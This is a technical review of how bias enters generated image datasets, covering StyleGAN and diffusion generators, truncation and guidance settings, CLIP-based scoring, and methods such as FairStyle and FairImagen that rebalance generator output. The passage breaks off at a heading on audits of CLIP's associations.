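# Bias in generated image datasets: where it comes from, how search can amplify it, and whether generated data can correct it

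## Generated image datasets and the kinds of bias they can carry

A synthetic image dataset is a set of images made by a generator, a model that turns a vector of numbers or a text prompt into an image. These datasets are usually used to train other models. Researchers now train face recognition systems, medical image classifiers and other vision models partly or wholly on synthetic images.

Image generators learn from photographs and can reproduce their biases. If the photographs show mostly light-skinned people, or mostly male surgeons, the generated images tend to do the same, and a classifier trained on them may work worse for people who rarely appear in them. But a generator can also produce extra images of people who were scarce in the photographs. Some researchers therefore propose using generated data to correct bias, while others expect it to spread bias.

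### Why people train on generated images

The most obvious reason to use generated images is cost. People have to take, collect and label photographs, while a trained generator produces large amounts of data cheaply. In *Quality-Diversity Generative Sampling for Learning with Synthetic Data*, Chang, Fontaine and colleagues (2023) start from this advantage and then ask what bias comes with it.

Privacy matters most for faces and medical images. Many large face datasets were scraped from the web, and their owners have since withdrawn a number of them because the people shown, some of them children, had never consented. Karpukhin, Bobkov and colleagues (2026), in *SynthFaces*, give this as a main motive for their dataset of 150,000 images of people who do not exist. However, a generated face is not automatically anonymous, because a generator can memorise its training pictures. Chung, Zhang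 and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, tested this risk with membership inference attacks, in which an attacker tries to determine whether a particular photograph was in the training set. They found that classifiers trained on good diffusion-model images could offer a better trade-off between accuracy and privacy than those trained on real images with DP-SGD, a method that limits the influence of any single training example. Karpukhin and colleagues claim no formal privacy guarantee for SynthFaces, because part of their system was trained on real faces.

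The remaining motive, covering rare cases, bears most directly on bias. Datasets of rare childhood diseases often hold only a few pictures per condition, so *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (2026) examines classifiers trained only on generated faces. Scarcity also makes it harder to check for bias. Ibrahim, Elen and colleagues (2026), in *Demographically-Conditioned Synthetic Medical Images for Bias Mitigation and Bias Detection*, point out that minority subgroups in medical test sets can be so small that the uncertainty about a classifier's accuracy on them exceeds the bias an auditor is looking for. Their generator takes demographic attributes as input, so it can add images of these subgroups. The generated images helped most when the classifier trained first on a balanced set of them and then on real images. This worked clearly better than mixing the two, and the classifier outperformed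 one trained on the full set of real images while using about a hundredth as many real images.

A generator still has to learn rare cases from some set of images. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) warns that generators overfit badly on small datasets, sticking too closely to individual training examples. Medical data are often both scarce and sensitive. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) reports that in fields such as medical triage and industrial manufacturing, generated images did not add the kind of variety that makes classifiers more robust. The argument from rarity is therefore stronger when a group is scarce in one dataset but the generator has learned it from another, and weak when hardly anyone has photographed the subject.

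### From photographs to a classifier

Chung and colleagues describe the process as a pipeline of generation, sampling and classification. A generator learns from training photographs, and someone draws images from it and keeps some of them. Each kept image gets a label, and a classifier learns from the labelled images. Bias can enter or change at any of these steps.

SynthFaces is a good example because its creators measured each step separately. They started with about 50,000 real faces from three datasets and converted each to an embedding, a vector that summarises the person's identity. They then trained a model to produce new embeddings for a given age, race and gender, and requested about 28,000 identities, with equal numbers for every group. Arc2Face, a diffusion model, turned these embeddings into faces. The team then removed images with odd colours or little detail, used vision-language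 models to reject faces that had visible defects or did not match the requested label, and removed identities that looked too similar. About 15,000 identities remained, and other generators placed each in about ten different scenes.

Filtering out defective images improved the quality of the pictures but, as a side effect, made the dataset less balanced. Karpukhin and colleagues measured balance with the Kullback-Leibler divergence from an even split, which is zero when all groups have equal shares and grows as the shares become less equal. For age, it rose from 0.0001 before filtering to 0.12 after, because the defective images were not spread evenly over the age groups. This is still far more balanced than ordinary face datasets (the photographs of FFHQ, described below, score 0.45 when averaged over age, race and gender).

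Generated images can be labeled in two ways. In SynthFaces, each label records what the team requested, so it is reliable only if the generator produced it. Another model can instead label the finished image, but that model's errors then become errors in the dataset.

### How StyleGAN and diffusion models make an image

StyleGAN is a family of image generators from Nvidia. They are generative adversarial networks (GANs), which train two networks against each other, one to make images and the other to tell them from real photographs. *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks* (Karras, Laine and Aila, 2018) introduced the first version and Flickr-Faces-HQ (FFHQ), the 70,000 portraits on which most StyleGAN face models have since trained. The portraits came from the photo-sharing site Flickr, "thus inheriting all the biases of that website", and most show light-skinned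 people.

To make a face, StyleGAN starts with z, a list of 512 random numbers. A small network of eight layers converts z into a second list of 512 numbers, w. The picture begins as a 4-by-4 grid that is the same for every face, and it grows through 18 layers to 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. At each layer the generator brings every channel of the unfinished picture to a standard mean and spread, then stretches and shifts it by amounts computed from w. These amounts are the "styles" that give StyleGAN its name. In the early layers they control pose, face shape and eyeglasses, and in the late layers mainly colour. New random noise at every layer determines details such as the position of single hairs.

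The generator converts z to w before making an image because the distribution of z is fixed in advance. A generator working directly from z would have to spread the training images over that distribution in proportion to how common they are. In an example from Karras and colleagues, the training set has no long-haired men, so the map from z to images becomes curved in such a way that no value of z produces one. The distribution of w is not constrained in this way, and attributes there lie closer to straight lines, so a step in one direction may change mainly a person's age. The spaces of z and w are both called latent spaces, meaning spaces of input vectors from which a generator makes images. Chang and colleagues look for under-represented faces in an enlarged version of the w space.

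During training, a text-to-image diffusion model receives images with random noise mixed in and learns to predict the noise. To make a new image, it starts from pure noise and removes a little at a time, often over dozens or hundreds of passes, whereas StyleGAN needs only one. In *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021) greatly reduced the computation by running this process on a compressed version of the image, which a decoder expands into pixels at the end. Stable Diffusion uses this method. A text encoder turns the prompt's words into vectors, and at each pass the model uses cross-attention to update every region of the image based on those vectors, weighting some more than others.

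GANs and diffusion models differ largely in how much control they give someone building a dataset. A standard StyleGAN face model has no input for "an old woman", so the user must find a vector that produces one. A diffusion model accepts the request in words, but anything the words leave open, such as the gender of "an engineer", depends on associations in the training data. GANs are also prone to mode collapse, where the output covers only part of the variety in the training data. Rombach and colleagues list avoiding this problem as an advantage of diffusion models.

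### CLIP and the cosine score

Someone who generates a hundred thousand images cannot inspect them all, so a second model often scores them. The usual choice is CLIP, which Radford, Kim and colleagues at OpenAI described in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021). They trained it on 400 million images from the internet and the texts that accompanied them. CLIP has an image encoder and a text encoder, which produce vectors in the same space. Each training step used 32,768 image-text pairs, moving the vectors of each true pair closer together and those of the roughly one billion false pairings apart. CLIP was given no definition of a face or a triangle and learned only which words tend to accompany which pictures online.

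Closeness here means cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors a and b:

cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (‖a‖ ‖b‖)

The numerator is the sum of the products of matching entries in the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of the vectors' lengths. Suppose an image has the vector (3, 4) and the caption "an old man" has (4, 3). The numerator is 3×4 + 4×3 = 24 and both lengths are 5, so the similarity is 24/25 = 0.96. For the caption "a red car" with the vector (4, −3), the numerator is 12 − 12 = 0, so the similarity is 0 and the first caption fits far better. Real CLIP vectors have hundreds of entries, but the arithmetic is the same. The result is the CLIP score, which can also compare two images.

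In an experiment with simple shapes, Chang and colleagues rated each image by its CLIP score for "A regular square or triangle" minus its score for "Splatters of colors". They labelled each image by the difference between its scores for a square prompt and a triangle prompt, with the dividing line at 0.01. With a margin that thin, a slight bias in CLIP is enough to change what the classifier learns. The pipeline can also use CLIP a second time, since early versions of Stable Diffusion process prompts with CLIP's text encoder.

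### Four kinds of bias

Representation imbalance means that groups or attributes have unequal shares. When Chang and colleagues drew faces at random from StyleGAN2, a 2020 image generator, they got about seven light-skinned faces for every dark-skinned one and nearly two young faces for every old one. Whether a share is too small depends on the baseline. In *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators*, Mucher, Pham and colleagues (2026) used the US census. They gave three models prompts that named an occupation, a place or a surname, then calculated what fraction of the images would have to show someone of another racial group to match the census figures for that prompt. The average was 31% for both Flux Schnell and Google's Imagen 4 Fast, and 45% for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large Turbo. Although Stable Diffusion was furthest from the census figures, it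 produced the widest range of skin tones. Imagen fell short of the census share of Black people for every prompt where that share was above 5%.

A dataset can be evenly balanced on each attribute and still contain a spurious correlation, a link between a label and an irrelevant attribute that holds in the data but not in the task. For example, a set of 49 red triangles, 49 blue squares, one blue triangle and one red square is half red and half triangles. A classifier that predicts shape from colour alone will be right on 98 of these 100 images, but only half the time on data where colour and shape are unrelated. Chang and colleagues trained a generator on data with this 98% pattern, and its random samples showed the same link between colour and shape. For faces, researchers often use BFFHQ, a version of FFHQ in which 95% of the "young" people are women and 95% of the "old" people are men.

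A generator can draw some groups less accurately or with less variety than others, which counting the images of each group will not reveal. *TrueSkin* (2025) compared requested with generated skin tones in three open models, using 200 images per tone for each model. SDXL had trouble with dark skin, SD3 with the middle of the range and FLUX with the lighter tones, so the disadvantaged group depends on the model. Lack of variety is harder to spot in a single image, but it gives a classifier fewer distinct faces to learn from than the number of images suggests. Mucher and colleagues compared faces by cosine similarity, using a face recognition model in place of CLIP, and found that the darkest-skinned faces from Imagen resembled one another much more (0.41 on average) than faces in the next band of skin tones did (0.18). Only 40 of Imagen's images fell into the darkest band, so the exact gap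 is uncertain, but the other two models showed the same tendency.

Stereotyped depiction is bias in how images portray a group, regardless of how often the group appears. *Bias Amplification in Stable Diffusion's Representation of Stigma Through Skin Tones* (2025) prompted three versions of Stable Diffusion with 93 stigmatised identities. The newest version, XL, depicted these people with skin about 14% darker than the earlier versions did. For 60% of the identities, its skin tones were also less varied than for people without a stigma. Such a pattern is often also a spurious correlation, but it does harm even if no classifier trains on the images, because people see them.

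### Inheritance and amplification

A generator can reproduce a bias in its training data or make it stronger. The difference shows up when a group's share of the training data is compared with its share of the output. Suppose 30% of the doctors pictured in a training set are women. The generator has inherited the imbalance if 30% of the doctors it generates are also women, and has amplified it if only 20% are.

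Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, put this into a formula for two groups, with an even split as the reference point:

A = |output share − 50| − |input share − 50|

| Share of women in the data | Share in the output | A, in percentage points | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 20% | 30 − 20 = +10 | amplification |
| 30% | 30% | 20 − 20 = 0 | inheritance |
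| 30% | 40% | 10 − 20 = −10 | reduction |

The formula assumes that both shares lie on the same side of 50%, so Seshadri and colleagues leave out occupations where the majority flips. It also understates losses in small groups. A fall from 3% to 1% counts as only two points, even though the group has lost two thirds of its share. For a spurious correlation, the relevant share is the proportion of images that follow the pattern. In BFFHQ, these are the images of young women and old men, so a generator trained on it amplifies the correlation if they make up more than 95% of its output.

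Estimates of how much a model amplifies bias depend on the training images used for comparison. Women made up 25% of the engineers in Stable Diffusion's training data and 10% in its output. However, the test prompts never mentioned gender, and among training images of engineers whose captions did not mention it either, the share of women was also 10%. The shares differ because captions often mention gender when it is unexpected. Among images of mechanics, 68% of those showing women had a caption that stated the gender, against 30% of those showing men. When Seshadri and colleagues compared the output only with training images whose captions resembled the prompts and left gender out, average amplification over 62 occupations fell from 12.6 points to 4.4. About two thirds of the first estimate therefore came from differences between the captions and the prompts.

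Many published claims of amplification make no comparison with the training data. Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2025), in *How I Met Your Bias*, argue that comparing generated images with real-world statistics cannot show whether a model strengthened a bias or merely copied it. The skin-tone results above have the same limitation, despite the word "amplification" in the paper's title, because they compare Stable Diffusion XL with its predecessors and other face datasets, not with its training data. Roos and colleagues also found that amplification can depend on the image-generation settings, since a single trained model produced output less biased than its training data with some settings and more biased with others.

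These shares also depend on how the race or gender of each pictured person is judged. An invented person has no race or gender to look up, so researchers use a model to classify the image. Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP. Mucher and colleagues used Google's Gemini, which agreed fairly well with human raters overall but much less well on who looked Hispanic. A small measured change may therefore come from the classifier rather than the generator.

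Input and output can be compared at any step of the pipeline. In SynthFaces, for example, the age groups were nearly even before filtering and less even after it. The same comparison works for quality-diversity search, which looks through a generator for many good images that differ along chosen dimensions. Chang and colleagues used such a search on StyleGAN2 and raised the share of faces that a classifier recognised as dark-skinned from 9.4% to 25.2%. *Discount Model Search for Quality Diversity Optimization in High-Dimensional Measure Spaces* (Tjanaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) uses example images to define what the search should find. Given photographs of landscapes, the search returns images of a hiker dressed for each one. Tjanaka and colleagues warn that the method may worsen the biases of the generator, the scoring model and the example images. This kind of search has therefore made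 one dataset more even but might skew another, which raises the question of when a generated dataset makes bias worse and when it can reduce it.

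## How a generator inherits and distorts the makeup of its training data

Chang and colleagues ran the same classifiers on FFHQ and on 50,000 random images from a StyleGAN2 model trained on it, so the two sets are directly comparable. Their skin-tone classifier was trained on photographs labelled on the Fitzpatrick scale, which runs from type 1 (lightest) to type 6 (darkest). They counted types 1 and 2 as light, 3 and 4 as mixed, and 5 and 6 as dark.

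| Attribute | FFHQ | Random StyleGAN2 images | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light skin | 73.1% | 69.8% | −3.3 |
| Mixed skin | 17.1% | 20.8% | +3.7 |
| Dark skin | 9.8% | 9.4% | −0.4 |
| Old | 35.1% | 37.0% | +1.9 |
| Feminine | 51.9% | 51.8% | −0.1 |
| Outdoor background | 68.0% | 73.8% | +5.8 |

StyleGAN2 reproduces the makeup of its training data, FFHQ, almost unchanged. The sevenfold surplus of light-skinned faces was already in FFHQ, and StyleGAN2 slightly reduced it. The backgrounds changed most.

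However, a combination of attributes can become rarer even when each attribute alone holds steady. *FairStyle* (Karakas, Dirik and colleagues, 2022) made a similar comparison with other classifiers. Women made up 58% of both FFHQ and the generated images, and the share of people with glasses fell only from 22% to 20%. But women with glasses fell from 8% of the images to 5%, while men with glasses rose from 14% to 15%. These figures are rounded, so the true loss for women with glasses is between two and four points, but even two points would be about a quarter of the group. The paper's figures for race, which used CLIP as the classifier, suggest that Black faces also became rarer. They imply that CLIP classified about 2.5% of the faces in FFHQ and 1.8% of the generated faces as Black.

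### Training sets with a controlled racial makeup

A comparison on FFHQ alone cannot show whether a generator would copy a different imbalance as faithfully. In *Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race*, Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues (2022) therefore built three training sets of 12,000 photographs each from FairFace, a face dataset with race labels. One was 80% Black and 20% white, one was evenly split, and one was 20% Black and 80% white. The researchers trained a separate model on each set using StyleGAN2-ADA, a version of StyleGAN2 designed for smaller datasets. Paid annotators then judged the race of the faces in 1,000 generated images per model.

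In all three cases, the training share fell within the 95% confidence interval of the output share. The same was true of a model trained on FFHQ, which the annotators judged to be 69% white and 4% Black. StyleGAN2-ADA therefore reproduced the balance of its training data, whichever group was in the majority. However, with 1,000 images, the margin of error is about 2.5 points for a share of 80% and 1.2 points for a share of 4%, so a group as small as FFHQ's Black faces could lose a quarter of its share without the test detecting it.

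Maluleke and colleagues also tested whether a generator produces worse images of a group when it was trained on fewer examples of that group. Annotators compared 54,000 pairs of images and picked the one more likely to be fake, and these choices were used to rank 3,000 images by quality. After an adjustment for how many white faces each model produced, 62% of the 25 best white faces came from the model trained on mostly white faces, and none came from the model trained on mostly Black faces. Of the 25 best Black faces, 57% came from the model trained on mostly Black faces. But the three models contributed roughly equal shares of the best 500 faces of each race, so the advantage appears only at the top of the ranking.

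Annotators also rated white faces higher than Black faces regardless of the training set. The generator may not be the cause, because annotators showed the same preference with real photographs, choosing white faces in 55.2% of comparisons. The photographs of Black people may have been of lower quality, or the annotators may have been biased. The usual automatic measure, Fréchet inception distance (FID), did not resolve the question. FID compares the statistics of features that a neural network extracts from real and generated images, and lower is better. The three models had almost identical values of 5.60, 5.63 and 5.68.

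### Truncation

People who generate faces often adjust the random vectors first to get better-looking pictures. The usual method is truncation, which moves each StyleGAN vector w towards the average vector w̄:

w′ = w̄ + γ(w − w̄)

At γ = 1 nothing changes, and at γ = 0 every image shows the same average face. Values in between give cleaner but less varied faces.

Truncation favours whichever group is the majority in the training data. With the FFHQ model, Maluleke and colleagues found that the share of Black faces fell from 4% without truncation to 0% at γ = 0.5, while the share of white faces grew. They then used a classifier to label 10,000 images at each of eleven levels of truncation, and found that in the model trained on 80% Black faces, the share of white faces fell instead.

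A simplified calculation shows why the loss is so steep. Suppose that skin tone varies along a single direction in the latent space, that faces follow a normal distribution around the average, and that a face looks Black if it lies more than 1.75 standard deviations out, as about 4% of faces do. At γ = 0.5 every distance from the average is halved, so only faces that started more than 3.5 standard deviations out still look Black, about 0.02% of the total. At γ = 0.75 the figure is about 1%. The real latent space is more complicated, but truncation removes the faces furthest from the average first.

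Truncation improved image quality only modestly. Annotators preferred images with γ = 0.5 to untruncated ones in 58.7% of comparisons, where 50% would mean no preference. A training dataset needs variety more than image quality, so this gain does not justify the loss of variety.

### What GANs leave out

Loss is easier to measure in images of faces, because every image contains one. *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2019) studied generators of whole scenes. It used a segmentation model, which assigns each pixel to a type of object, to compare the area that each type covered in training photographs and in generated images. People, cars and fences covered less area in the images from a model trained on pictures of churches than in the photographs it was trained on.

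They then took photographs containing the missing objects and searched for the closest images the generator could make. *Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data* (2025), a survey, describes this search as working on the generator's intermediate layers as well as its input. The generator left the missing objects out and drew a plausible scene without them, rather than blurring or distorting them. Checking images one at a time for defects will not reveal this kind of loss, since each picture looks fine.

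One proposed explanation lies in what GAN training penalises. *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* (2018) discusses the view that it tends to minimise the reverse Kullback-Leibler divergence, where p(x) is the probability of an image x in the data and q(x) its probability in the output:

KL(q‖p) = Σ q(x) log [q(x) / p(x)]

Suppose 90% of the training images are of type A and 10% are of type B. A generator that makes only type A has a reverse divergence of log(1/0.9), or about 0.11, a small penalty for losing a tenth of the data. If it makes even a few images of a kind that never occurs in the data, p(x) is zero for those images and the penalty is infinite. The penalty for leaving out rare images is therefore much smaller than the penalty for drawing them badly. Swapping p and q would make the penalty for leaving out type B infinite. A second possible cause, from the same discussion, is that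 the network judging the images is too small to detect what is missing.

### Diffusion models trained on faces

Perera and Patel (2023), in *Analyzing Bias in Diffusion-based Face Generation Models*, found that diffusion models copy the proportions of their training data less faithfully than GANs, despite being less prone to mode collapse. They trained a small diffusion model on all of FFHQ, and the share of women rose from 55.3% in the photographs to 58% in the output. A second model, trained on 28,760 FairFace photographs of Black and white people, raised the white share from 57.5% to 66%. The race classifier was 97% accurate on real photographs. If it was equally accurate on generated faces, its errors could account for about three of those 8.5 points.

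Perera and Patel next trained diffusion models and StyleGAN2-ADA on balanced sets of 300 to 10,000 images. The GANs produced a nearly even racial split at every size and a nearly even gender split with more than 1,000 images, but too few people aged 11 to 20 or over 60. The diffusion models produced mostly white faces, especially with 5,000 and 10,000 images. Their gender balance followed no clear pattern, and on subsets of FFHQ they leaned towards women at 300 and 10,000 images but towards men at 1,000. Some of the skew from the smallest training sets came from memorisation, because the models copied certain photographs more often than others.

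These results are a warning about small diffusion models trained on modest datasets, such as a laboratory with a specialised collection might use, but they do not show that diffusion models in general amplify bias. With 10,000 racially balanced images, the diffusion model's FID was 97 for white faces and 89 for Black faces, against 18 and 17 for the GAN. A model that reproduces its training images so poorly may well get their proportions wrong too.

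### How captions and prompts inflate amplification

Most of the amplification that Seshadri and colleagues first measured in Stable Diffusion disappeared when they compared its output only with training images whose captions resembled the prompts and didn't mention gender. Each correction also helped on its own. Leaving out captions that mentioned gender reduced average amplification from 12.6 points to 8.7, and choosing the captions most similar to the prompts reduced it to 6.8.

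Similarity between training captions and prompts matters because the same word can mean different things in each. Training captions containing "president" covered the heads of companies and sports organisations, but a bare prompt for "a president" produced national leaders, often American ones. The training and generated pictures would differ in gender balance even if the model had copied every association exactly.

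Finally, Seshadri and colleagues used the training captions themselves as prompts, and amplification fell to 0.7 points. That figure somewhat understates what the model adds by itself, because many of the captions state the person's gender and the model nearly always follows them. Captions without gender words give a better estimate of 2.1 points.

Some amplification remains unexplained, and it varies with the prompt's wording. After both corrections, prompts beginning "A photo of the face of" showed 1.1 points of amplification and those beginning "A portrait photo of" showed 8.7. Wording also changes the raw share of women, who made up 9% of attorneys in portrait photos but 65% of attorneys "at work". Estimates and datasets made with a single prompt are therefore unreliable. Seshadri and colleagues could not test how much CLIP's text encoder contributes to the remaining amplification, because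 CLIP's training data are not public.

### How generation settings change the bias

Roos and colleagues avoided the caption problem by training their own diffusion models on data with a known bias. In Biased MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, each digit appears on its own background colour in a fixed share of the images, such as 90%. Researchers can tell from the pixels whether a generated digit follows the pattern, so they don't need a gender classifier, which can make mistakes.

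One of the settings they varied was guidance, which makes a diffusion model follow its prompt or class label more closely. At each denoising step the model makes one prediction with the label y and one without it, and the difference is exaggerated:

s̃(x, y) = s(x, y) + g [s(x, y) − s(x)]

Here x is the noisy image, s is the model's estimate of how to change it, and g is the guidance scale. The output followed the colour pattern less often than the training data did when guidance was low and there were few denoising steps, and more often when guidance was high. Users raise guidance to get sharper pictures that fit the prompt, much as they use truncation, and both reduce variety.

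Truncation and guidance do not always remove the same things. Truncation pulls images towards the average, whereas guidance pushes them away from the average of all classes. Roos and colleagues tested guidance on a version of the digits with ten background colours, including grey, which lies in the middle of the colour range. At high guidance, the grey backgrounds disappeared and bright colours such as red and green became more dominant.

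The number of denoising steps also affected the gender balance. Roos and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion 2.1 for "A portrait photo of a lawyer" with between 6 and 250 steps. As the steps increased, the share of men rose from 94.9% to 98.7%, so women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to one in 77. An automatic score of image quality levelled off early, so the later steps reduced the share of women with almost no visible improvement in the images. Roos and colleagues do not call this amplification because they had no matching figure for the training data.

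They think the bias sets in early. In the digits, the background colour was the first feature to appear, and adding fresh noise affected the bias only in the middle of the process, while the colour was being decided. They suggest that a random disturbance is more likely to push an image into the common pattern than out of it, because most routes from noise to image end in that pattern.

The same trends appeared on BFFHQ, the face dataset that links age with gender. The paper gives the training bias for this dataset as 95% in its text but 99.5% in one chart, so the point at which bias reduction turns into amplification is uncertain for faces. The digit results, which do not have this discrepancy, are enough to show that a bias figure for a diffusion model is hard to interpret without knowing the model's settings.

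### A recognisable signature

All these studies count attributes chosen in advance. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) tested whether generated images also carry features that nobody listed. They trained a classifier to tell which of three large web datasets (YFCC, CC and DataComp) an image came from. Its accuracy on real images was 82.0%, compared with 33.3% for guessing. They then trained a separate diffusion model on each dataset and repeated the test with only generated images, where accuracy was still 77.6%.

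Part of that result could come from the generators, since three separately trained models might each leave their own traces. In a second experiment, Zeng and colleagues had a language model write short captions for real images from each dataset, then gave all the captions to one image generator, SDXL-Turbo. The classifier identified the original dataset for 58.1% of the resulting images. Since only the captions differed between datasets, at least some of the signature comes from what the pictures show. For example, YFCC has many outdoor scenes with people, while DataComp has many digital graphics.

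Zeng and colleagues studied differences between datasets, which they distinguish from social bias. Their experiment shows that balancing skin tone and gender in a synthetic dataset leaves many other inherited regularities in place. Any of these could become a spurious correlation if it coincides with a label.

### Audits of current text-to-image models

Most audits measure bias but not amplification, because they do not compare a model's output with its training images, which are often unavailable or too numerous to match to prompts. In *Stable Bias* (2023), Luccioni, Akiki and colleagues generated images for 146 occupations and had a captioning model describe them. Of the captions that mentioned gender, 38% referred to women for Stable Diffusion 1.4, 33% for Stable Diffusion 2 and 20% for OpenAI's DALL·E 2. Women's share of these occupations in the United States was 47%.

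The low figure for DALL·E 2 may partly reflect filtering, which can change the makeup of a training set before training begins. According to Luccioni and colleagues, the model's developers found that removing explicit images from the training data had increased bias, and they had to add further corrections.

The census comparison and skin-tone tests described earlier show that the problem persists in newer models. In *ContextBias*, Kolli, Emami and colleagues (2026) tested whether a stereotype weakens when a person appears outside their usual setting. They generated 66,240 images of 92 occupations with FLUX.1, Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Qwen-Image. Some prompts gave only the occupation, some added a fitting place and activity, and others added an unrelated place and activity, such as a doctor exercising in a park.

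The backgrounds and camera angles changed with the setting, but the typical clothes, tools and gender mostly did not. Kolli and colleagues measured how concentrated the images were on a few values of each attribute, from 0 (all values equally common) to 1 (a single value). Pooled over all occupations, concentration was 0.047 higher in unrelated settings, so changing the scene did not loosen the stereotypes. Builders of synthetic datasets often vary the scene to add variety, as the SynthFaces team did, but this will not by itself make the people in the images more varied.

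Their score for single stereotypes divides how common a feature is, in percent, by one plus the number of percentage points by which it varies between settings. For female dancers, three of the models scored 100 and FLUX.1 scored 19.7. The low score does not show that FLUX.1 drew many male dancers, because a model whose dancers were women 98.5% of the time, with a variation of only four points, would also score 19.7.

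### Correcting the generator itself

Developers can try to remove an inherited imbalance by changing the generator or its inputs so that ordinary random samples come out balanced. Karakas and colleagues did this for StyleGAN2 by editing individual style channels. To find the channel that controls glasses, they took 128 random faces, raised and lowered one channel at a time, and recorded how much a glasses classifier's score changed. They chose the channel with the largest effect and added the same constant to it in every image, adjusting the constant until the classifier detected glasses on half the faces.

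Adding a constant to each channel cannot balance two attributes jointly, because glasses are rarer among women than among men. For pairs, the amount added to the glasses channel depends on the value of the gender channel, and vice versa. With this method, the divergence from an even split over the four combinations of gender and glasses fell from 0.25 to 0.0002. The adjustment took about four minutes, without retraining the generator. FID rose only from 14.11 to 14.72, and some rise is expected whenever the output moves away from the makeup of the real photographs.

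On these figures, the correction has almost no downside. But the edit shifts existing faces until enough of them cross the classifier's decision boundary, so it may produce many borderline cases and add little variety within the rare group. Either problem would barely affect FID over the whole set. Karakas and colleagues did not train a classifier on the balanced images, which would have tested their value as training data more directly.

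For text-to-image models, Fu, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *FairImagen*, change the vectors that represent the prompt. They start with example prompts that name a group, such as "a lady playing computer", and look for a smaller set of directions P that keeps the meaning of the prompts but not the differences between groups:

minimise −Tr(PᵀΣP) + λ‖BP‖²

Σ describes how the prompt vectors vary, and each row of B is the average direction of one group's prompts. The first term rewards keeping variation, the second penalises keeping group differences, and λ sets the balance. Only removing gender information can produce people who look oddly gender-neutral, such as men who look feminine, so Fu and colleagues also add a random shift along the group directions.

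They tested the method on Stable Diffusion 3 with prompts for 100 occupations. Their fairness score is 1 when all groups are equally common and 0 when only one appears. With two genders, the score is twice the share of the less common one. The results for correcting gender and race together were as follows.

| Method | Gender fairness | Race fairness | Fit to prompt | Image quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
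| No correction | 0.163 | 0.193 | 0.785 | 0.574 |
| Instruction to avoid bias | 0.287 | 0.304 | 0.764 | 0.591 |
| FairImagen | 0.537 | 0.320 | 0.753 | 0.544 |
| Group named in each prompt | 0.690 | 0.478 | 0.747 | 0.574 |

FairImagen raised the rarer gender's share from about 8% to 27%, but with some loss of image quality and fit to the prompt. It did less for race, scoring 0.389 when it corrected race alone and only 0.320 when it corrected gender as well. Naming a group in each prompt gave fairer results for both gender and race, with no loss of image quality and almost the same fit to the prompt.

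Fu and colleagues treat naming the group in the prompt as an upper bound, because someone has to write a separate prompt for each image. That is a real obstacle for a public image service, where users write their own prompts, but a minor one for a dataset builder, who can fill in the groups with a short script. They also count it as an advantage that FairImagen leaves a medieval blacksmith male, which fits the history, whereas naming groups produces female blacksmiths too. Anyone who wanted a balanced set of blacksmiths would count FairImagen's result as a failure.

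Both corrections depend on how accurately a model classifies faces by group. FairImagen's scores come from an automatic face classifier, and Karakas and colleagues warn that a biased classifier will distort their edits, especially for race, where they had no classifier and used CLIP instead. If CLIP counted many medium-brown faces as Black, the corrected generator would look balanced by CLIP's count but still produce few dark-skinned people.

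## Bias in CLIP when it is used to score and compare images

The generator is only one source of bias in a synthetic dataset. CLIP is often used to judge which images are good, identify what they show and measure how much they differ from one another, so its errors also shape the dataset.

### Quality scores, attribute scales and distances

Chang and colleagues used CLIP in all these ways when they built their face dataset. To score quality, they subtracted an image's similarity to a negative prompt from its similarity to a positive one, as in their experiment with shapes:

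score(x) = cos(x, t₊) − cos(x, t₋)

Here x is the CLIP vector of the image, and t₊ and t₋ are the vectors of the positive and negative prompts. For faces, the positive prompt was "A detailed photo of an individual with diverse features" and the negative prompt was "An obscure, fake, or discolored photo of a person".

The same formula gives an attribute scale if the prompts describe opposite ends of an attribute, such as "A person with dark skin" and "A person with light skin". A face with similarities of 0.27 and 0.24 to these prompts scores 0.03, and one with 0.23 and 0.26 scores −0.03. Chang and colleagues built four such scales, for skin tone, gender presentation, hair length and age.

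Subtracting the negative prompt removes what the two prompts have in common, since every portrait resembles any description of a person to some extent. If all vectors have length 1, the score equals x · (t₊ − t₋), so it measures how far the image lies along a single direction in CLIP's space. That direction may not isolate one attribute. In *CLIP2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Zhu and colleagues (2021) looked for the main directions in which the CLIP vectors of face images vary, and found that one direction can mix several attributes, such as age and facial expression. If the direction between two age prompts is mixed in the same way, smiling will change a person's age score.

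CLIP can measure the distance between two images without a prompt, using the cosine similarity of their vectors. Chang and colleagues discouraged near copies by lowering an image's score according to its similarity to its closest match in a random selection of recently generated images.

When CLIP underrates images of a group, filtering by its score removes good images of that group. Suppose the scores of two groups are normally distributed with the same spread, and the cut-off keeps the top-scoring 10% of one group. If CLIP scores equally good images of the other group half a standard deviation lower on average, only 3.7% pass.

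An error in an attribute scale puts images in the wrong place on it. If CLIP partly confuses dim lighting with dark skin, badly lit pictures of light-skinned people will fill the dark end of the scale, and a dataset spread evenly along it will still contain few dark-skinned people. Chang and colleagues' scale did capture skin tone at least roughly, since a separate classifier also found many more dark-skinned faces in the resulting dataset. An age scale worked less well in *Differentiable Quality Diversity* (Fontaine and Nikolaidis, 2021), which searched StyleGAN for pictures of Jennifer Lopez at different ages, using the prompt "A small child" as a stand-in for age. The search produced older-looking faces on younger-looking heads. When the prompt was replaced with "A frowning person", the search found convincing young faces, which showed that the generator could make them but the age scale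 had not led the search to them.

Errors in CLIP's distances between images distort measures of how varied a set of images is. If CLIP gives two different Black women more similar vectors than two different white men, a penalty for similarity will treat the women's pictures as near duplicates. Two pictures of the same face can also count as very different because their backgrounds differ.

### Audits of CLIP's associations

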